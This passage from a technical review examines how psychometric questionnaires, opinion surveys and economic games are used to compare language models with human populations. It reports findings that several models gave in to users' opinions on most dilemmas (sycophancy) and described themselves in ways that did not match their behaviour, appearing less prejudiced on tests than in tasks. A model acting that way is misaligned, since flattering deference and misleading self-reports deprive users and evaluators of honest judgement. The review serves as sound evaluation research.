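Here W is the Wasserstein distance, which Schwager and colleagues later used to compare prompts, and N is the number of answers. Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score depends on the order of the answers. If everyone chooses "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that chooses the next answer down scores 0.67, and one that chooses "not at all" scores 0.

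All 60 groups were closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Post-training also changed which groups a model resembled. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 when compared with both liberals and very conservative people, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. People aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers were far from all nine models.

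The scores fell not only because of a change in the opinions expressed, but also because text-davinci-003 gave one answer a probability above 0.99 on most questions, whereas any large group of people is divided. If people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four answers, a respondent who always gives the same answer can score at most 0.73, however common that answer is. The same limit would apply to a single person taking the survey. Santurkar and colleagues checked for this by sharpening each group's distribution towards its most common answer, and text-davinci-003's answers then came close to the typical views of liberals and moderates. A model can therefore get a low alignment score because it gives a common answer too consistently.

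Alignment scores also don't show which way a model differs from a population. A model to the left of the population and another equally far to the right can get the same score, so researchers can't convert the score into a percentile.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 of them from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

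JS(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is the model's distribution, Q is the country's, and the sums run over the possible answers. This measure ignores the order of the answers, so both models in the "a great deal" example would get a similarity of 0. The two datasets can therefore rank the same models differently.

Durmus and colleagues found that an Anthropic model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they told it to answer from a particular country's perspective, its answers moved towards that country's but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably make its answers closest to those of that language's speakers.

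Later work qualifies that last result. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that prompting models in the language of a country's questionnaire brought them closer to its population than other steering methods, though models still matched most countries poorly. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) uses a third measure, the straight-line distance on a map where social scientists place countries by their average values. Researchers can also train a model to answer more like a population. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), training on survey answers consistently reduced the distance on OpinionQA across groups and polls.

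A model can match a population's answers to each survey question without reproducing the correlations between them. A population might be evenly divided on both gun control and abortion, with mostly the same people on the liberal side of each. A model that answered each question at random would match both distributions but miss the correlation. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests whether models reproduce such correlations in World Values Survey data. Neither persona prompts nor training on a group's text fully reproduced them, although training matched the answers to individual questions better than persona prompts did.

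### The Schwartz questionnaire and centred scores

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people everywhere recognise ten basic values, including benevolence, achievement, power, security and tradition, and differ mainly in how they rank them. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. Pellert and colleagues included a revised version among the tests they gave to BERT models.

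Some respondents give high ratings to almost every portrait, and this habit varies between countries as well as individuals. The questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, so testers cannot separate the habit from the values in the way Meyer and colleagues did. Schwartz recommends centring the scores instead:

c = x − x̄

where x is the respondent's score on one value and x̄ is their average rating over all the items. If a habit adds the same amount b to every rating, it adds b to both x and x̄ and cancels out. Centring also removes any real difference in how strongly respondents hold values in general. Schwartz accepts this loss because his theory concerns priorities, which guide a person's choices when two values conflict.

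Centring changes what a comparison with a population means. In an invented example, a model averages 5.4 for benevolence and 5.0 across the whole questionnaire.

| Benevolence score | Model | Norm group: mean (SD) | z | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred | 5.4 | 4.7 (0.7) | 1.0 | 84 |
| Centred | 0.4 | 0.8 (0.5) | −0.8 | 21 |

The model rates benevolence higher than most people do but gives it less priority over its other values. The first row would justify calling the model "more benevolent than most people" only if its high ratings reflected something besides a habit of rating everything highly. The second row supports only a claim about priorities, since a model that gave every portrait a 6 and one that gave every portrait a 1 would both get a centred score of 0 for every value.

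A model's score for one value also affects its centred scores for the other nine. Suppose post-training lowers a model's rating of power from 3 to 1. If the ten scales are equally long, x̄ falls by 0.2, so every other centred score rises by 0.2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that would move the model from the 50th to the 66th percentile on benevolence, even though its answers to the benevolence items hadn't changed. Most assistants probably reject the power items more firmly than people do, so a researcher who finds that a model "prioritises" kindness should check how much of the result comes from its low power score.

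### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Post-training creates a further problem for attitude tests, because it makes one answer to many of their items much more likely than the rest. One such item is "Women are too easily offended", from the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2026) gave 17 models this test, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a respondent gives to care, fairness, loyalty to a group, authority and purity.

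Jung and colleagues measured reliability as the share of answers that stayed the same after a change that should not matter. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 144 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency more. Only 19 percent of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism test stayed the same, compared with 86 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some of this inconsistency is ordinary random variation. On the racism test, 70 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers stayed the same when the options were reversed, and 64 percent did when the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon.

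Correlations between the tests had the signs that human research predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (0.47). Models that placed more value on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism (0.43), and those that placed more value on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). But with 17 models, the 95 percent confidence intervals for all three correlations include zero, even if one treats models from the same family as independent. The interval for the correlation of 0.47 runs from about −0.01 to 0.78.

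Jung and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that human referees tend to use more for one sex.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who described themselves as Black or white. The score was the gap in prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to the two groups.
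- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which moral concerns the advice supported.

Test scores predicted this behaviour poorly. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave worse in the task. Correlations for the moral concerns were negative or weakly positive. A model could therefore score as less sexist than nearly everyone in a norm group and still write stereotyped reference letters. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions trigger safeguards that ordinary requests for a letter do not.

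Both tasks have weaknesses that could affect the ranking of the models. In the reference letters, the list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man uses "his", so grammar alone raises the sexism score. In the housing task, a model needs to know which neighbourhoods are prosperous before it can recommend them unequally. The gap was close to zero for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, and among the Qwen 2.5 models it rose steadily with size, from 0.86 to 3.21. Larger models may know the cities better and also know which answers on a racism test are acceptable, which would produce a negative correlation even if prejudice on the test and in the task were unrelated. Even with these weaknesses, the experiment does not support using the test scores to predict behaviour.

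### One model, two languages

In a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China tested whether a model gets the same personality scores in different languages. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, they gave the 60-item BFI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat in English and Chinese, and also tested Le Chat in French. They ran each version 30 times.

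According to press reports, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 on openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in Chinese. In the English-language norms that Sakai and colleagues used for an older version of the questionnaire, 4.74 would be at about the 87th percentile and 4.03 at the 53rd. This comparison is only illustrative, but it puts ChatGPT-4o's language gap at about one human standard deviation.

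A translated item can be easier to agree with than the original, which would shift a model's scores even if its disposition stayed the same. But this effect alone should have shifted both models' scores in the same direction. Separate Chinese norms would not remove the difference between the models, since they would adjust both models' Chinese scores by the same rule. At least part of the change must come from how each model responds to the language. Chance is unlikely to have produced a gap this large over thirty runs, but the runs don't show whether another Chinese translation would give the same result.

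People's answers can depend on language too. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes research in which Chinese-English bilinguals expressed more positive attitudes to mental health issues after reading a scenario in English. So a model that answers differently in two languages may be no less consistent than a bilingual person. To find out, researchers would have to give the same bilingual people the survey in both languages, because separate English and Chinese norm groups don't show how much one person's answers change with language.

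Human norms in different languages may not be comparable. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of research on people, reports that the Big Five structure generally held up across 56 nations, but that openness items worked less well in parts of Asia and Africa. A comparison of 31 countries supported metric invariance for every trait except neuroticism, but comparing averages requires the next, stricter level of invariance. A single international norm would therefore be doubtful even for human respondents.

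The language effect also appears in newer models and on other tests. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 items, five times each in English and Chinese. In Chinese, the models' answers generally put more weight on purity, loyalty and authority and less on fairness. GPT-5.4's answers changed least. Much of the difference between models persisted across languages. A classifier trained on the models' English answers, including which items they left unanswered, identified the model from its Chinese answers up to 78 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by guessing.

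### Items a model does not answer

Shao and colleagues sent each item up to five times and kept the first valid answer. They recorded the 13.3 percent of items that failed all five times as unanswered. This category combines refusals, statements that an item doesn't apply to an AI, and empty or badly formatted replies. They also limited replies to 32 tokens (words or word fragments), so a model that began with an explanation may have run out of space before it reached a number.

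| Model | Items without a valid answer after five attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.7 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | about 3 each |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 1.9 |

The retry rule hides many of the failures. If an item has probability p of failing on each independent attempt, it fails all five times with probability p⁵. With an overall failure rate of 13.3 percent, the failure rate on the first attempt could be anywhere from 13.3 percent, if the same items always fail, to 67 percent, if all items are equally likely to fail. A tester who asked each question once could therefore find a much higher failure rate for the same models.

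Models most often left items unanswered when the items presupposed a human life. They left 27 percent of the emotional stability items and 27 percent of the loyalty items unanswered, but under 4 percent of those about dominance or cruelty. For example, one loyalty item in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is about pride in the history of one's country, but a language model has no country. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Kimi-K2 left 34 percent unanswered in English and 6 percent in Chinese, so part of the difference between its scores in the two languages may arise because the scores are based on different sets of items.

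The gaps affect percentiles because Shao and colleagues averaged whatever items remained. Suppose a model answers only the four of ten emotional stability items that mention no feelings. Its score then comes from a shorter test with different content, while the norm group answered all ten. Researchers could rescore the norm group on the same four items, which would make the comparison fairer but less reliable. Filling the gaps with the scale's midpoint would be worse, because it would treat "this does not apply to me" as a moderate opinion.

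Santurkar and colleagues avoided gaps by leaving the refusal option out of the calculation. This made little difference in 2023, when refusal rates were as low as 1 or 2 percent. If a model refused with 90 percent probability, the reported opinion would be based on the remaining 10 percent and might be an answer users almost never see.

### Choosing the norm group

A claim such as "more cautious than most people" means that a model's score is above the median of some group, so its meaning depends on which group is used.

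| Norm group | What the claim would mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| World population | More cautious than the median adult worldwide | The test must work the same way across languages and cultures |
| The model's users | More cautious than the median person who uses it | The group changes as people join or leave |
| A profession | More cautious than the median nurse or accountant, for example | The result applies only to that kind of work |
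| One country | More cautious than the median adult there | The result may not hold in other countries |

World population is the most natural reading of "most people", but it is also the hardest group to sample. The World Values Survey comes close for opinions, and its questions were written for people who can be at home in one country and believe in one religion or none. Psychologists usually have norms from students or online volunteers in a few countries, so in practice a claim about people in general often rests on one of the narrower groups. (The 108,314 people in the economic games discussed later are a large sample, but size alone doesn't make a sample representative.)

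Users are a sensible norm group for testing whether an assistant will take risks that the people it serves would not take themselves. But an assistant's percentile among users can change even when the model stays the same. If a company starts selling a coding assistant to hospitals, and the new users are more cautious than the existing ones, the assistant's percentile for caution falls.

For a model that does a particular job, the most informative comparison group is usually people in that profession. An assistant that checks drug doses could be more cautious than 80 percent of adults but less cautious than 80 percent of pharmacists, and only the comparison with pharmacists helps a hospital decide whether to use it.

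A single country is often the practical choice of comparison population, because good national samples exist and because laws and customs differ by country. The model should then take the test in that country's language, and the norms should come from people who took the same version.

Researchers can often avoid picking one group by reporting a percentile for each. A model's percentile in a combined population is the average of its percentiles in the parts, weighted by population, so a model that scores above the median in every country also scores above the combined median, whatever the countries' sizes. If it scores above the median in some countries and below it in others, as in the tradition example, whether it scores higher than most people overall depends on how many people live in each country.

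## Whether questionnaire answers predict what models do

Whatever the norm group, a questionnaire percentile ranks a model by how it describes itself, which may not match how it behaves. People's answers predict their own behaviour only roughly, so the fair test is whether a model's answers predict its behaviour equally well.

### Human benchmarks

Broad personality traits predict any single behaviour only weakly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite research on people in which a trait's correlation with a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* describes a meta-analysis in which self-control questionnaires correlated only 0.10 on average with laboratory tasks of mental control. Some researchers attribute this result to unreliable tasks.

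Questions about a particular behaviour predict it better than general questions do. According to Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior, people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have over it. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) combined 185 independent studies. The average correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.47 across the 48 tests that reported it. Intention and perceived control together explained 31 percent of the variance in self-reported behaviour, but only 20 percent in behaviour that researchers observed or took from records.

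Suppose a caution questionnaire correlates r with how cautiously people act in some task, and both measures are normally distributed. A person with a questionnaire score of z then acts more cautiously than the median person with probability

P = Φ(rz / √(1 − r²))

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a value. For someone at the 93rd percentile (z = 1.5), the probability is 62 percent if r is 0.20 and 79 percent if r is 0.47. Tossing a coin would give 50 percent. Even a sound human percentile on a broad trait is therefore a poor guide to one particular choice.

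Both benchmarks describe differences between people. An equivalent study of language models would have to compare many models, but few studies include enough. In a sample of 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.42 to 0.69. Researchers have therefore mostly run each model many times and checked whether its answers and behaviour vary together across runs. Unlike the human benchmarks, this measures variation within a single model.

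### Coherent answers that did not predict choices

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, took this approach with 12 post-trained models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Llama model with 405 billion. (This is a different team from the Han and colleagues who tested what models know about questionnaires.) They used the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). Each model answered 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

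The post-trained models' answers were coherent. Their Big Five scores varied 40 percent less than those of the six base models they were built from. Self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as it does in people.

The same 12 models then did tasks that the researchers had adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, they played the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards add points and bad cards bring a penalty.
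- For implicit bias, they matched words such as "good" and "bad" with social groups, for example with names common among Black or white people.
- For honesty, they answered factual questions and stated their confidence, then stated it again on review. The researchers scored how well confidence matched accuracy and how far the two ratings agreed.
- For sycophancy, they answered moral dilemmas, then answered them again after a user had given the opposite opinion.

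About 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, well above the 5 percent expected by chance. Repeated runs of one model are not fully independent, though, and this can inflate the count. Only 52 percent of the significant associations had the direction found in people, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Among individual models, only Qwen3 235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82 percent. GPT-4o matched 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, but both confidence intervals included 50 percent.

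Counting how often correlations go in the right direction works even when the correlations are weak. If a trait and a behaviour had a true correlation of 0.20, a sample of 27 independent runs would show the right direction about 84 percent of the time. The averages for the individual traits ranged from 45 to 62 percent.

Han and colleagues also tried to change models' behaviour by assigning them personalities. An agreeable personality strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A self-controlled personality raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking. Serapio-García and colleagues, however, found that assigned traits carried over from questionnaires to social media posts. The results may differ because the studies measured different kinds of behaviour. A model can express "extremely talkative" directly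 in the style of a post, but "self-controlled" does not specify how many cards to turn over in a risk-taking task.

### Questions about the task itself

A broad trait may be the wrong predictor of what a model does. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the researchers from the 2025 study, compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on the same four kinds of task.

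The new questions described a way of doing the task, which the researchers call a policy. Before the card game, for example, the model rated from 1 to 7 how far it intended to follow a loss-averse strategy over the next 20 rounds, or in other runs a gain-seeking one. For sycophancy, the two policies were judging independently and deferring to the user when uncertain. The instructions did not tell the model to act as it had answered. The researchers tested each model on both policies under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, which gave about 54 pairs of answers and behaviour per task. They scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in the questions.

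When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit bias task. The Big Five did far worse under the same conditions, with best correlations of 0.06 and 0.07 on the three tasks other than implicit bias. Only 3 of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of those three were in the wrong direction.

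The near-zero results don't prove that the Big Five traits are useless for comparing models. When a model answered the inventory in two separate conversations under matched settings, its scores correlated only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. The small differences between runs of one model were almost pure noise. If the repeatability of a score is 0.05 and its true correlation with behaviour is 0.20, the observed correlation will be at most 0.20 × √0.05, or about 0.04. The same problem probably affects the 2025 study. (High internal consistency does not solve it, because the items can agree within one run and still change together in the next.)

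Comparing the models' averages is closer to how human norms are used. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks, as expected from the theory, with a standardised slope of 0.63. But models that described themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, contrary to prediction, and the other six slopes were not significant. Eleven models are too few to settle whether self-reports predict behaviour. A later section describes another gap between self-report and behaviour, found with a questionnaire written for AI and given to 25 models.

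### The same questions in a separate conversation

The average of 0.40 is close to the human figure of 0.47, but a model that does the task in the same conversation can still read its earlier answers. Armitage and Conner included only studies that measured behaviour after the intention, so their participants did not have their answers in front of them when they acted. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations. This is a somewhat harder test than the human one, since people may remember their answers.

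In the table, the implicit bias, sycophancy and risk-taking rows use the intention questions, and the honesty row uses the attitude questions. The last two columns show how strongly answers correlated between the two set-ups, and how strongly behaviour did.

| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of answers | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
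| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The link with honesty mostly remained, the link with sycophancy disappeared, and the link with risk-taking was weak in both versions. The negative link with implicit bias also remained. Only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across all tasks combined, at about 0.65 each. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, which had done best in the 2025 study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

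These correlations need careful interpretation because each one combines data from two policies. On every task except risk-taking, the points in the same-conversation data form two clusters, one for each policy, with no smooth trend within either. Two clusters can produce a correlation even if answers and behaviour are unrelated within each policy, as with the mixture of base and post-trained models described earlier. Such a correlation shows that a model's answers and behaviour both differ between two policies, whereas the human figure shows that people with stronger intentions towards the same behaviour are more likely to carry it out.

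Implicit bias is the clearest example. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the negative correlation with a pattern seen in some people, who show more bias when they try to suppress it. The scoring allows a simpler explanation. A model that always sorts words by stereotype fits the "fast, intuitive" policy well and the "unbiased" policy badly. If it also expresses a stronger intention to follow the unbiased one, the correlation between intention and fit is strongly negative, even though the model's behaviour never changes. In the data, the questions barely affected the amount of bias. When the researchers compared matched runs under the two policies using the unadjusted bias scores, the correlation was 0.16.

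The honesty result has a related weakness. Its two policies, reporting calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, are different goals that need different measures. Part of the correlation could arise because models both endorse one policy more than the other and score higher on its measure. The researchers treat honesty as a provisional case. Risk-taking has a lower correlation but better evidence of a real link within a conversation. Its data points show a trend within each policy, and the correlation rose to 0.46 in matched runs, where a general habit of giving high ratings cancels out.

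### A stable state or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why answers and behaviour might agree. Some stable state of the model, formed in training, could shape both. Or the questionnaire could prime the behaviour, so that the model acts differently because text about a policy is already in the conversation. A simple pair of equations separates the two. Let s be the stable state, A the answer and B the behaviour:

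A = αs + e

B = βs + γA + u

The coefficients α and β are the effects of the stable state on answers and behaviour, γ is the effect of having answered the question, and e and u are unrelated errors. The covariance is then

Cov(A, B) = αβ Var(s) + γ Var(A)

In separate conversations the answer is no longer there to influence the behaviour, so γ is zero and only the first term remains. (The wording of the questions can also prime behaviour, whatever the answer, and a new conversation removes that effect too.)

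The second effect was large for sycophancy. The models gave in to the user on almost none of the dilemmas after questions about independent judgement, on 43 percent after questions about deferring, and on 55 percent without any questions beforehand. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in after the questions about independent judgement, but gave in most of the time without any questions. A tester who used only the same-conversation version would conclude that these models stand by their views and describe themselves accurately, but the models would usually give in to users.

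If a model's behaviour matches its questionnaire answers only because the questionnaire came earlier in the same conversation, the questionnaire has primed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Such a match cannot support a claim about disposition, because a disposition should be present even when nobody has just asked about it. For example, a percentile for caution is useful to a hospital only if it applies to conversations that begin with a question about drug doses and contain no questionnaire.

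Even questions that do not mention the task can change how models behave. After the Big Five Inventory, the models turned over an average of 13.2 cards per round, compared with 8.9 when they had answered no questions. They gave in to the user on 17 percent of the dilemmas instead of 55 percent. Behaviour measured after a personality test in the same conversation is therefore slightly different from what users see.

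A link between answers and behavior that holds across separate conversations may reflect a stable state, but it can also come from settings the conversations share, such as the system prompt. A model can have a disposition that a questionnaire fails to detect. The models' implicit bias was nearly the same with and without the questions, so it appears to be a stable tendency, but their questionnaire answers did not reflect it accurately. A tester could have found it only by giving the models the sorting task. Cheating tasks, covered in a later section, also test behavior directly, but they measure a different aspect of honesty.

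Assigning characters to the models did not restore the missing links between questionnaire answers and behavior. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 short character descriptions, such as a retired Saudi businessman and a youth pastor who plays video games. The correlation between openness scores from two separate conversations rose from 0.01 to 0.61, so the characters made the answers more consistent. But the correlation with behavior fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty and rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy, and no model that had lacked a clear positive correlation gained one.

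### Questionnaire profiles and likely replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used ordinary requests for advice and opinions, which are closer to what most users ask of an assistant than card games or word sorting. They compared two profiles of each of eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. One profile came from the model's answers to long and short versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and the Big Five Inventory. The other came from the probabilities the model assigned to particular replies to those requests.

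The replies belong to a dataset called Value Portrait, which has 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had also filled in short questionnaires. If people who scored higher on a value or trait tended to identify with a reply, with a correlation of at least 0.30, the reply received that label. A model's score for a value or trait c was

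score(c) = average over queries of [average of log P(reply | query) over the replies labelled c]

The researchers then ranked the ten values and the five traits by score and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

| Profiles compared | Values | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
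| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires largely agreed with each other but not with the replies. Trait correlations for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, but these figures mean little because correlations between random rankings of five traits have a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages over eight models are less noisy, and the gap between the first row and the other two was statistically significant for both values and traits.

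The method measures what a model would be likely to write if it had to choose among prepared replies, but a model may never write any of them. To check this, Song and colleagues sampled ten replies from the model for each query and ranked them with the five prepared ones by probability. The most probable prepared reply typically came fourth out of fifteen, so at least one was usually plausible. Reply length can also distort the scores, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A value whose labelled replies happen to be long therefore gets a low score in every model. Correcting for length changed some of the correlations, but the gap between questionnaires and replies remained.

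When the researchers derived the labels from four fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest, people identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles. The dataset alone is therefore unlikely to explain the mismatch in models. The link in people is modest, however. The value attached to a reply explained 8.4 percent of the variation in the raters' average ratings, against 2.3 percent expected by chance. In models it explained no more than chance. The raters were judging how similar the replies were to their own thinking, so the human check compares one kind of self-report with another.

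The wording of the questionnaires may be part of the reason. As in the earlier study of data contamination, models could usually tell what a questionnaire item measured, but their accuracy was close to chance for the replies. A model that recognises several items as being about agreeableness can answer them all alike without being agreeable. To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, changing "Is talkative", for instance, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49 percent of the variation in a model's answers to the original Big Five Inventory, compared with 24 percent for the rewritten version. The average agreement between answers and replies also improved. The effect on the values questionnaire was smaller and could have been due to chance.

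Telling models to answer as a demographic character also affected the two profiles differently. The researchers gave seven of the models characters such as a young, right-wing or university-educated person, and compared the resulting changes with differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.60 for the longer values questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. The characters changed which replies the models favoured, but not in the way that values differ between real groups.

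Value Portrait includes data from people, but it cannot show at what percentile of the human population a model's behaviour falls, because people and models were measured differently. People rated how much they identified with each reply, while the models' scores are the probabilities that they would write it. A direct comparison requires people and models to make the same choices under the same rules, as they can in economic games.

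## Economic games: chatbots placed among 108,314 people

Economists use simple games with money to study how people weigh their own gain against fairness, trust and risk. The rules are short, so a chatbot can receive the same instructions as a person, and its choices can be compared directly with people's. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They tested two OpenAI models from March 2023, which they call ChatGPT-3 (GPT-3.5-Turbo) and ChatGPT-4 (GPT-4). OpenAI has long since replaced both, so the study's method now matters more than its results.

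The human data come from 108,314 people. According to an earlier version of the paper, *A Turing Test* (2023), 88,595 of them played games on MobLab, a platform for classroom economics experiments. The other 19,719 filled in a Big Five questionnaire on a public website.

### Six games and the dispositions they are meant to show

- In the dictator game, a player decides how much of $100 to give to a stranger, who has no say. Economists read the gift as altruism.
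- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $100, and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The offer is supposed to show fairness, and the lowest amount the responder would accept shows spite, since rejecting an offer costs both players money.
- In the trust game, an investor passes any part of $100 to a banker. The amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to return. The investment indicates trust and the return indicates reciprocity.
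- In the public goods game, four players have $20 each and choose how much to contribute to a shared project. Every player receives half of the total, so a contributed dollar returns 50 cents to the giver and $1.50 to the others. Contributing indicates cooperation.
- In the bomb risk game, a player opens any number of 100 boxes and earns money for each, but loses everything if one contains the bomb. Opening 50 gives the highest expected payoff, and opening fewer indicates risk aversion.
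- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $700 and the other nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so cooperating is read as a cooperative disposition.

These readings are open to dispute, because a selfish proposer who expects strangers to reject low offers may also offer half. Mei and colleagues compared different weightings of a player's own payoff and the partner's, and found that pure self-interest best explained the choices of both people and chatbots in the ultimatum game.

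### How the test compares a chatbot with a person

The researchers compared the chatbot with human players statistically, without human judges. For each game, they calculated what share of people had made each choice. They then drew one choice at random from the chatbot's 30 or more sessions and one from the human players. The choice that was more common among people counted as the more human one, and equally common choices were a tie. They repeated this 10,000 times per game. As a benchmark, they ran the same contest between two random people.

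Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, replaced the random draws with an exact formula for the chatbot's win rate:

W = Σₖ Σₗ qₖ pₗ 1{pₖ > pₗ}

Here qₖ is the share of the chatbot's choices that were option k, pₖ and pₗ are the shares of people who chose options k and l, and the last term is 1 if more people chose k than l and 0 otherwise.

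In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, 45.12 percent of people cooperated and 54.88 percent defected, while ChatGPT-4 cooperated 91.67 percent of the time. Against a random person, ChatGPT-4 wins only when it defects and the person cooperates, which happens 3.8 percent of the time (0.0833 × 0.4512). It loses when it cooperates and the person defects, which happens 50.3 percent of the time (0.9167 × 0.5488). When two random people play, each wins 24.8 percent of the time.

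A chatbot that always defected would win 45.1 percent of these contests and never lose. By this measure it would look more human than people do, though no population always defects. W is the average of each option's win rate, weighted by how often the chatbot chooses it, so it cannot exceed the highest of those rates. In every game, the best strategy is therefore to always give the most common human answer. A model that exactly reproduced the human distribution would only equal the human benchmark.

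Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a judge who also knew how often the chatbot makes each choice could do better. If a choice is equally likely to come from either source, the probability that it came from the chatbot is q / (q + p), where q is how often the chatbot makes that choice and p is how often people do. ChatGPT-4 gave $50 in every dictator game, and about 21 percent of people did, so the judge would assign an 83 percent probability that a $50 gift came from the chatbot.

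"Indistinguishable from a random human" thus means that a single choice by the chatbot is about as common among people as a randomly drawn person's choice. A chatbot can meet that standard and still be far from the human average, or give a set of answers that no group of people would give.

### Results by game

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports human means and standard deviations from the same platform for the first five roles in the table. The other human figures come from Mei and colleagues. Some of ChatGPT-4's figures are calculated from the average payoffs Mei and colleagues published. The last two columns show how often ChatGPT-4's choice was more common or less common among people than a random person's choice. The remaining comparisons were ties.

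| Role | People: mean (SD) | ChatGPT-4: mean (SD) | More typical (%) | Less typical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: gift | $25.7 (21.7) | $50 (0) | 46 | 34 |
| Ultimatum proposer: offer | $44.1 (20.0) | $50 (0) | 66 | 0 |
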